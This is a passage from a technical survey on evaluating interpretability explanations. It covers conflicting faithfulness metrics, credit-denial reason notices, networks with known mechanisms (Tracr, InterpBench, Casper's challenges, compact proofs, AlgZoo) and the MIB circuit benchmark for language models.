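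The ranking of methods also changed between datasets. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input, and DeepSHAP is a method based on it that takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images according to most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images according to almost all metrics. Gevaert and colleagues used a different network for each dataset, so the images may not be the only cause. Even so, this weakens the case for copying ImageNet, because Hardt's defence of benchmarks depends on stable rankings, and those of attribution methods apparently often change with the dataset.

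### Hundreds of metrics in shared toolkits

Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature systematically for metrics that can be computed without experiments on people. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups with similar procedures. They also classify metrics by the quality they are meant to capture:

- parsimony
- plausibility
- coverage
- fidelity
- continuity
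- consistency
- efficiency

Some of the variety is therefore harmless. A metric for how short an explanation is and one for how accurately it describes the model should be able to give different answers. The conflicts in the four-input example are more troubling because all three metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness.

Toolkits reduce one source of confusion by collecting metrics in shared code, so that research groups can run the same program instead of writing their own. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 review that counted 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. They list 27 for Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues for feature attributions. Its metrics fall into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and formal axioms. OpenXAI, introduced by Agarwal and colleagues in 2022, includes two metrics that add random noise to inputs. The prediction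 gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the model's output changes when the noise affects the inputs an explanation ranks highest, and a larger change is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures the same change for the remaining inputs, where smaller is better.

Even with shared code, users still have to choose among the metrics and decide on settings such as the amount of noise. In our two-input model with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, suppose an explanation ranks $x_1$ first. PGU then adds noise to $x_2$, and the noise affects the output only if it pushes $x_2$ above 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this practically never happens and the explanation gets a perfect score. If the standard deviation is 1, it happens about 16% of the time, and the same explanation of the same model gets a worse score.

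### Two scores for explanations in words

Metrics also give conflicting results for the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models. One of its six datasets consisted of 310 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from ECQA.

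One metric comes from a framework called LExT and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, then judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. The score is the share it judges answerable.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer, then answers the original question with the new explanation in front of it. The score is 1 if its answer changes.
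- The model names five important words, which a program removes. The score is 0 unless the model then recognises that it lacks the information to answer. If it does, the program removes the words one at a time, and the score is the share of these removals after which the model again reports too little information.

The other metric, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues, uses only a rewriting test. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to support a particular alternative answer. It then answers the question again in a separate session with the edited text. If it switches to that alternative, the original explanation counts as faithful.

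This rewriting test gives a yes-or-no result, so Dhaini and colleagues also converted the LExT average to yes or no, labelling an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. The two metrics gave opposite labels to 48.3% of the ECQA explanations on average, ranging from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B. The average over all six datasets was 50.4%.

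The exact figure depends on the cutoff, and some disagreement would arise by chance. If the metrics labelled explanations independently, and called shares $a$ and $b$ of them faithful, they would disagree on a share

$$a(1-b)+b(1-a).$$

If $b$ is one half, the result is one half whatever the value of $a$, so we would expect about 50% disagreement if one metric's results were coin tosses. Neither metric is consistently stricter. On ECQA, an average of 104 explanations per model passed only the LExT metric and 46 passed only the rewriting test, but on a dataset of questions about causes the averages were 32 and 70. The disagreement is more striking because one of the LExT metric's three parts is a similar rewriting test.

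Neither metric gives strong evidence about how the model reached its original answer. A model that follows whatever text it is given will pass the rewriting test even if its explanation had nothing to do with that answer. An explanation can also contain the answer to every question written about it and still be false. Dhaini and colleagues accept that the metrics do not reveal the model's hidden reasoning, and advise against treating either as ground truth.

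Dhaini and colleagues used the explanations that scored best on the LExT metric or the rewriting test as worked examples in prompts for school mathematics problems. Compared with randomly selected explanations, those chosen by LExT lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and those chosen by the rewriting test lowered it by 40.5 points.

### What an explanation claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* tries to explain why metrics with the same name conflict. It argues that we can judge an explanation's accuracy only once we know what the explanation claims. Suppose both inputs to our two-input model are 1, and an explanation picks out $x_1$. The claim that $x_1$ is enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests, is right because keeping only $x_1$ still gives 1. The claim that the output depends on $x_1$, which comprehensiveness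 tests, is wrong because deleting only $x_1$ doesn't change the output.

The analysis writes each metric in a common form, which it calls a faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ to make, such as the original picture against a copy with some squares overwritten. The rule $\ell$ scores each comparison according to what the explanation is supposed to mean, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one comparison, with all the selected inputs removed, and $\ell$ is the drop in the model's output. AOPC uses the same $\ell$ but averages it over a series of comparisons with progressively more of the picture removed. For infidelity, $\ell$ instead penalises the gap between the predicted and actual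 change in the output.

The analysis rewrites eight metrics in this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. It then considers three possible reasons why the metrics disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of faithfulness, share one idea that leaves important details open, or be measuring exactly the same quantity with different errors. The analysis favours the second reason, because the metrics all check claims against the model's outputs but differ in which claims they check and which comparisons they use.

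This is convincing for the eight metrics, but it is partly a result of how the analysis selected them. The common form covers only metrics that judge a fixed model by its outputs on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and metrics based on the rival idea that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal calculations.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

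According to the analysis, the setting in which people use an explanation can settle some of the open details. Its test case is credit decisions. A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a single method for choosing them.

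Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values. Their method groups related inputs into factors an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and divides the difference among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares. The method ranks notices of a given length exactly as one version of the faithfulness functional does, so each choice in the method can be examined separately.

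One choice is the reference profile. The analysis supports using a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, although their illustration uses a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each input. The official interpretation includes one example that compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score and another that compares them with the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a profile near the threshold but don't require it.

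The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the setting does not clearly determine it. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk if corrected alone |
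|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice listing the two factors with the largest Shapley shares would give missed payments and inquiries as the reasons, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

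Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero, just as two redundant inputs did when each was deleted alone. The analysis therefore doesn't include a replacement rule. Its conclusion is that lenders should justify using a division of joint effects to choose which reasons an applicant sees.

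The case narrows the choice of reference, but mostly it moves the disagreement from the metric to the purpose of the notice. That is some progress, because regulators and applicants can more easily debate whether a notice should help people correct errors than the merits of a correlation. But Congress also wanted notices to discourage discrimination, which requires them to state the real basis for the lender's decision, even when the applicant can do nothing about it. A lender that could choose the purpose after seeing the results could pick whichever metric favoured the notice it already wanted to send.

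## Small networks whose mechanism is known in advance

When metrics disagree, researchers can check them against a network they have built to have a known mechanism. They run an interpretability method on the network and compare the explanation with the design. They can't do this with an ImageNet classifier, because nobody knows in detail how one works.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds such networks with a compiler, which translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and keep a list of numbers for each position. Two kinds of layer take turns updating these lists. An attention layer contains one or more heads, which copy information between positions, while an MLP layer works on each position separately.

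One of their examples calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the program into a network in six steps:

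1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Turn each operation on single positions into an MLP block, and each operation that combines positions into an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own place in the lists of numbers.
6. Write out the weights.

The finished network keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. It has four layers because the layout must start with attention and alternate with MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. In a correct explanation, the first MLP layer marks every x with a 1, and the head in the second attention layer averages these marks over the current position and all earlier ones. A circuit that included the last MLP layer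 would be wrong. An explanation in which the network counts the x's and then divides by the number of tokens would predict every output correctly, but it would also be wrong because the network never stores a count.

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and store each variable separately. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the lists of numbers into fewer dimensions. For the program above, six dimensions worked about as well as 14. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The original has a separate switch for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed version apparently stores the position as a single number. The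 program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked.

### Training a network to follow a design

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gets more realistic weights by training new networks to follow a known design. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow the design of a Tracr network, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

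The training relies on activation patching. The network runs on one input, $b$, but one of its components gets the value it would have on another input, $s$. Making the same swap in the design gives the output the network should produce, and training penalises any difference between that and its actual output.

This penalty alone doesn't stop other components from affecting the output. Suppose the design calculates $3x+2$ in one step, which is assigned to component A, and the network's output is the sum of A and two other components, B and C. A holds $3x+2$, B holds $x$ and C holds $-x$. The total is always right, and if A's value is replaced with its value for another input, the output is right for that other input. But on the input 1 the network outputs 5, and if B gets its value for the input 4, the output becomes 8. B affects the output, so an answer key that listed only A would be wrong.

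Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty for components that are supposed to do nothing. Let $H$ be the design, $L$ the network, $V$ a component of the design, $\Pi(V)$ the matching part of the network and $U$ a part with no match. If $L_{U\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the output on $b$ when $U$ has its value from $s$, and $y_b$ is the correct output, the two penalties are

$$\text{Loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,L_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\,L_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

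The 16 main networks were trained until every swap in a validation set gave the right output. In networks trained without the added penalty, parts outside the circuit still affected the output.

The circuits are a good answer key, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the key may not be entirely correct. When they replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced them with zero, others mattered too. However, many researchers consider zero an unreliable replacement. The penalty also allows an unused component to add a constant to the output, which setting the component to zero would remove.

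In the one layer plotted, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's weights are. The networks also behave more like trained ones when a circuit-finding method is used to select which parts to remove.

### An undisclosed rule for MNIST digits

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had a different complaint, which was that people who study small networks usually choose the network and the task themselves, and can pick ones that suit their method. In February 2023 he published a small convolutional network as a challenge to others. He had trained it on MNIST images labeled by a rule he made up, which divides them into two classes. Contestants had to find the rule and explain how the network worked. They got the network and the images but not the labels. He told them that the rule was simple and that the network was 95.58% accurate on test images,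 and he gave them one picture, a handwritten 1, as a hint.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge within a few months and described their method in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* (2023). They began with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 units. They reduced each image's 200 values to two and plotted them. The points formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along both arms. They then generated the images that activate each unit most. Many looked like a 1, and many others looked like a 1 with black and white reversed. The hint image lay at the tip of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other arm.

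They concluded that the network puts an image in class 1 if it strongly resembles either the hint or its negative, and otherwise in class 0. If $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ and $c_p$ the brightness of the same pixel in the hint, both from 0 to 1, their measure of resemblance is $\sum_p x_p(c_p-\tfrac12)$. Casper's actual rule used the total difference in brightness between the image and the hint, with small and large differences in class 1 and medium ones in class 0. The two rules are almost the same. If every pixel in the hint were pure black or white, then

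$$\sum_p|x_p-c_p|=\sum_p c_p-2\sum_p x_p\left(c_p-\tfrac12\right),$$

so a high resemblance is a small difference and the reverse. Only the grey pixels in the hint make the rules diverge. Their version gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images.

They also tested the mechanism. They had classed 48 units as detectors of the 1, 31 as detectors of its negative and 121 as useless. If this was right, replacing a unit's value with its value on another image that is equivalent under their explanation should not change the network's labels. When they did this to all the units at once, a test called causal scrubbing, 93–94% of the labels stayed the same. A simpler test had misled them at first. Setting the detectors of the negative to zero moved almost every image into class 1, because the resting level of those detectors is below zero.

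Casper confirmed the winning solution by reading it, without using a metric. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he calls the solution a clear win for this kind of research but regrets the hint, because it let another person find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. A contest that scored only the rule would have given that person full marks even though they had not explained how the network worked internally.

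In a companion challenge, Casper trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two classes by a complicated formula. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII 1*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report that the network had mostly memorised the shapes of the two regions. It applies two learned filters and outputs class 1 if a pair passes both. This explanation kept about 94% of the network's labels under causal scrubbing, but they could not recover the formula and argued that nobody could, since the network had not learned it. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He had fixed only the training labels, so the formula was the wrong ground truth for judging an explanation of the network. Tracr and InterpBench avoid this problem by fixing the mechanism itself.

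Each challenge took the pair about 24 working hours, plus further days for testing and writing up. Even though the networks were tiny, this was much slower than the hourly scoring that helped speech recognition.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score explanations without comparing them to a known correct one. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then measure how high the bound is and how much computation the proof takes. Running the network on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism, but that proof is enormous. Understanding the mechanism should make most of the computation unnecessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for any explanation of a network's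 causal mechanism, whichever method produced it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each step up) and copying what they attend to. The task has $64^4$, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues use the way attention averages its inputs to prove that many of these need no separate check. For example, the network must be right on 5, 20, 9, 12 if it is right on simpler inputs with the same maximum and last number, such as 5, 20, 5, 12 and 9, 20, 9, 12. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs use the whole explanation to replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

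| Proof | Proved accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, more approximations | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less calculation than checking every input, and gives up less than five points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof reduces the calculation by another factor of 16 but gives up 25 points. Gross and colleagues take the lost points as a sign that the explanation is not fully faithful, meaning that its simplified version of the network differs from the real one. They have some direct evidence for this from several of the proofs, which treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number. The proved accuracy was higher for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. For the type of proof with the clearest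 trend, the closeness of the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks.

The score also depends on how well someone writes the proof. One algebraic trick for adding up uncertain terms raised the sub-cubic result from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length, so a low score may come from a clumsy proof of a good explanation. The method also can't always rank two explanations, because one may allow a shorter proof and the other a higher proved accuracy.

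The most serious limit is scale, because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the worst possible damage. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and each unexplained part of the network can shift the lead by up to 1 point. With four such parts, the worst-case lead is $-1$ and the proof fails, even if the shifts nearly always cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proved accuracy was worthless. Their networks had no MLP layers, and they suspect that in larger networks there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't add up.

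### AlgZoo's unsolved networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, asks for an estimate of the accuracy instead of a proof, based on reasoning about the weights and not on running the network on examples. Researchers can try this on ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The networks perform four kinds of simple task, and ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

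The smallest network ARC describes for that task has ten parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. From its analysis ARC built a version by hand that never makes a mistake. After both numbers, its two hidden units hold

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,x_0-x_1).$$

If the first is positive, $x_1$ is larger and the network outputs position 0. If the second is positive, it outputs position 1. The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly unbalanced. ARC calculated from this imbalance that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

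ARC scores such an estimate in two ways. The first compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. Estimating the failure rate of the ten-parameter network by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, while ARC's calculation took a handful of operations. The second, surprise accounting, adds up in bits the coincidences that had to be checked for the explanation and whatever remains unexplained. ARC counts an explanation as complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the ten-parameter network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. ARC says only that this total "plausibly" equals the selection from training, so its conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a guess.

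A network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers is more or less understood by the same standards. The next network ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that one of its 16 hidden units tracks the largest number so far, and worked out approximate formulas for four others. Most of the remaining 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. Sampling is hard to match here, since 1,000 random sequences already give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points (one standard error). ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and has posed it as an open challenge. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling can be surprisingly hard.

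### What failure on an easy case can show

All of these networks are artificial, tiny or both, so success on them may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters. A tool could do well on a compiled transformer because each variable is stored in its own place. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a "minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is still informative, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in a small network will not give faithful results on a large one.

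Their argument works only if the method fails for a reason that also applies to large networks, and some failures on InterpBench may not meet that condition. Gradients in its networks are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output. Gupta and colleagues suggest this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. If so, those failures are mostly a product of how the networks were made. The networks also have too few features for a fair test of sparse autoencoders, which Gupta and colleagues left out for that reason.

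Casper, Gross and colleagues, and ARC trained their networks in the ordinary way, so failures to explain those networks are harder to dismiss. If nobody can account for the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters, it is very unlikely that anyone can fully explain a language model today. Partial explanations can still be useful. The students who saw LIME's maps of the wolf and husky classifier could tell that it relied on snow, though they couldn't calculate its accuracy.

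Casper calls his own challenges "completely toy" and wants future ones to use realistic networks. A reader replied that toy problems take little effort, isolate one difficulty at a time and let immature methods develop. Casper answered that toy problems and hand-picked tasks had helped to make the field unproductive. Both can be right, since toy problems are useful for rejecting methods early but become a problem when researchers stop there. Nobody can compile a full language model, so researchers who want a known answer in a large network have to plant a particular behaviour in it, and the rest of the mechanism stays unknown.

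## Benchmarks for circuits and causal variables in language models

Researchers who look for circuits in language models have usually picked their own task, model and metric, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test on ordinary trained models. It has two tracks. In one, competitors submit the parts of a model that they claim carry out a task. In the other, they submit the location where they claim the model stores a particular piece of information, such as the digit carried in a sum.

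### Tasks, models and paired inputs

Both tracks use four tasks:

- Name completion, known in the field as indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should output "Mary".
- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer. A question may state that a box is brown, ask for its colour and offer four colours labelled A to D.
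- School science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, split into an easy and a hard set.

Interpretability researchers had already studied tasks involving names and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had studied them, so progress on them is less likely to come from years of tuning on the same examples. The second track also includes RAVEL, an existing dataset of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

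The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark leaves out model-task pairs in which the model does the task badly. For example, GPT-2 gets only 3% of the science questions right, so there is no successful behaviour to explain.

Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of it used in activation patching. In one unfinished sentence, Nick and John have been at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. The model has to name that person, and the answer is "John". In the version used for testing circuits, Bob offers the nail, so neither name is clearly right. To test a circuit, a program runs the model on the original sentence but gives every component outside the circuit the value it has on the sentence about Bob. If the circuit contains everything that matters,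 the model should still favour "John" as strongly as before. Because the replacement values come from running the model on another sentence, this method avoids part of the problem that grey squares cause in photographs.

The choice of counterfactual also determines what the circuit has to explain. For a multiple-choice question, moving the right answer from D to C tests how the model tracks the answer's position, while replacing the letters with numbers tests how it produces the label. Mueller and colleagues fixed the pairs of original and counterfactual prompts in advance so that competitors cannot choose the ones that suit their method.

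### How closely it follows the common task framework

The benchmark has the main parts of the ImageNet challenge. Anyone can download the training, validation and public test data. Competitors upload their circuits or variable locations to a server, which scores them on a private test set. Each track has its own public leaderboard. For the name task, the private set has 1,000 sentences with names and objects that appear in none of the public data, so a circuit that works only for certain names should do badly. The private set of colour questions has only 50 examples, so a single one can change an accuracy score by two percentage points.

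ImageNet's organisers, however, had a label for every hidden photograph, whereas nobody has the correct circuit for Llama. The server instead measures how the model behaves after an intervention. The circuit track compares this behaviour with that of the intact model, and the variable track compares it with a simple algorithm that the benchmark's makers proposed as a hypothesis.

The private test set contains new inputs but uses the same four models that competitors have already studied. A high score therefore shows that a circuit still works on new sentences, but not that the method used to find it would work on a different model, which is what someone choosing a method would want to know.

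### Two scores from one ratio

Before a language model outputs a word, it gives every candidate a number called a logit. Let $m$ be the gap between the logits of the right answer and a rival. If $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, $-1$ with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit intact. Then $f=4/5=0.8$, so the circuit recovers 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

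The ratio can exceed 1, because some components push against the right answer. Suppose the empty circuit's gap is 0, one group of components raises the gap by 5, and another lowers it by 2. The full model's gap is then 3, while a circuit with only the helpful group has a gap of 5 and an $f$ of about 1.67. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with an $f$ of 3.48 for one type of sentence. As the circuit gained features, $f$ fell towards 1.

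Whether a value above 1 is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help a model do a task and for finding every part that affects it. They made a separate score for each aim. Both use circuits of many sizes, so that a method does not win through a lucky choice of size. If $C_k$ is a method's circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

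$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. In practice the server measures $f$ at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines, which is the trapezoidal rule. Here is an invented example with three sizes:

| Method | $f$ at 0.1 | $f$ at 0.5 | $f$ at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.955 | 0.215 |
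| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

For method A, the CPR is

$$0.4\cdot\frac{0.6+1.3}{2}+0.5\cdot\frac{1.3+1.0}{2}=0.38+0.575=0.955.$$

For Method A's CMD, the distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which give $0.14+0.075=0.215$. Method A has the better CPR because its medium-sized circuit omits components that work against the right answer, while Method B has the better CMD because its medium-sized circuit behaves just like the model. A method whose circuits matched the model perfectly at all three sizes would have a CPR of only 0.9, which is lower than A's. CPR is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy, although it is useful for finding the components that help.

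The benchmark uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Including a component adds all of its outgoing connections to the circuit's size, and including part of a component adds a proportional share. For example, including a quarter of the neurons in a component with eight outgoing connections adds two connections. In this benchmark, a "neuron" is any single number in a component's list of values.

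Because the integral runs over the share of connections, large circuits dominate both scores, with those containing 50% to 100% of the connections making up half of the range. Randomly chosen circuits in GPT-2 score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD for the name task. They would get exactly these scores if they recovered nothing until they included half of the connections and $f$ then rose in a straight line to 1. Small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand, have little effect on either score. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the connections or below and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would still be only about 0.03, which is close to the leading scores on several tasks.

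### Which circuit methods score well

The direct way to measure the importance of a connection is to patch it and record the change in $m$. A model has a great many connections, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching avoids these runs with an estimate based on gradients. If $a$ is the value a connection carries on the original input and $a'$ its value on the counterfactual, the estimated effect is

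$$(a-a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate is accurate only if $m$ changes linearly with $a$. Suppose $m=a^2$, with $a=3$ and $a'=1$. The true change is $9-1=8$, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6\times(3-1)=12$. Averaging the gradient between 1 and 3 gives 4, and the estimate becomes $4\times(3-1)=8$, which is correct. Some variants of attribution patching use this averaging, which comes from Integrated Gradients.

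The table shows some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column is for an extra network that Mueller and colleagues trained, following InterpBench's method, to have a known circuit for the name task. That column gives the chance that a random connection inside the true circuit ranks above a random one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Known circuit |
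|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

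The version that averages gradients while moving gradually between the two inputs did best overall on CMD and CPR. Patching each connection directly did worse than its faster approximation on Qwen. One possible cause is that Mueller and colleagues ran direct patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Another is that it tests each connection alone, and removing several together can have quite a different effect, as with the redundant inputs in the two-input model.

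The method in the second-last row finds its circuit by replacing values with averages instead of counterfactual values. It scores much worse than ordinary attribution patching on the name task with GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected this kind of gap because the benchmark scores circuits with counterfactual values. This gives ordinary attribution patching the same sort of advantage that RISE had on the deletion test.

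In the column where the correct answer is known, the methods rank differently than they do on CMD. Plain attribution patching and the version with mean values both score higher than the overall winner. The winner only ties with information flow routes, a method that compares components' outputs and inputs without intervening and has poor CMD scores elsewhere. This column covers one artificial network and one task, which is too little to overturn the ranking, but it is the benchmark's only check of CMD against the truth.

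### Swapping the carry in a sum

The other track tests whether a model stores a particular variable in a particular place. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model uses the method children learn at school. To calculate 17+25, it would add 7 and 5, keep the 2, carry the 1 and add it to the tens digits, which gives 42.

An interchange intervention tests this by changing only the carry. The program runs the model on a second sum, 30+47, where the carry is 0 because 0 and 7 add up to less than ten. It copies the internal values that supposedly store the carry, then runs the model on 17+25 with those values swapped in. If the hypothesis is right, the last digit is still 2 but the tens digit becomes $1+2+0=3$, so the model should output 32. An output of 42 means the swapped values didn't control the carry, and 77 means the program copied much more than the carry.

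Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that come out as predicted. Let $D$ be a set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. If $H_c(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ with its variable taken from $c$, and $N_c(b)$ is the model's output after the matching swap, then

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\big[H_c(b)=N_c(b)\big],$$

where the square brackets count 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark uses this for every task in the track except names, where it compares logits. It drops inputs that the model gets wrong without any intervention, so the score concerns only the model's successes.

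Competitors must also choose what kind of unit to swap inside the model, which can be raw neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or directions that mix many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such directions so that swapping them produces the intended output. For raw neurons and SAE features, Mueller and colleagues trained a filter that chooses which ones to swap. The table gives IIA for Llama in per cent, averaged over layers.

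| What the program swaps | Carry in addition | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 54 | 77 | 75 | 58 |
| Selected raw neurons | 47 | 66 | 68 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 38 | 58 | 64 | 50 |
| All values at that point | 35 | 46 | 53 | 47 |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesis being tested. More importantly, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than raw neurons, and in this table they did worse. People train SAEs because single neurons are supposed to be poor units of explanation. DAS's lead suggests that they are, since mixtures of neurons worked better than single ones, but the SAEs did not find the useful mixtures. Mueller and colleagues tested two public collections of SAEs on variables that researchers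 had named in advance. SAEs might still help someone who does not yet know which variables to look for.

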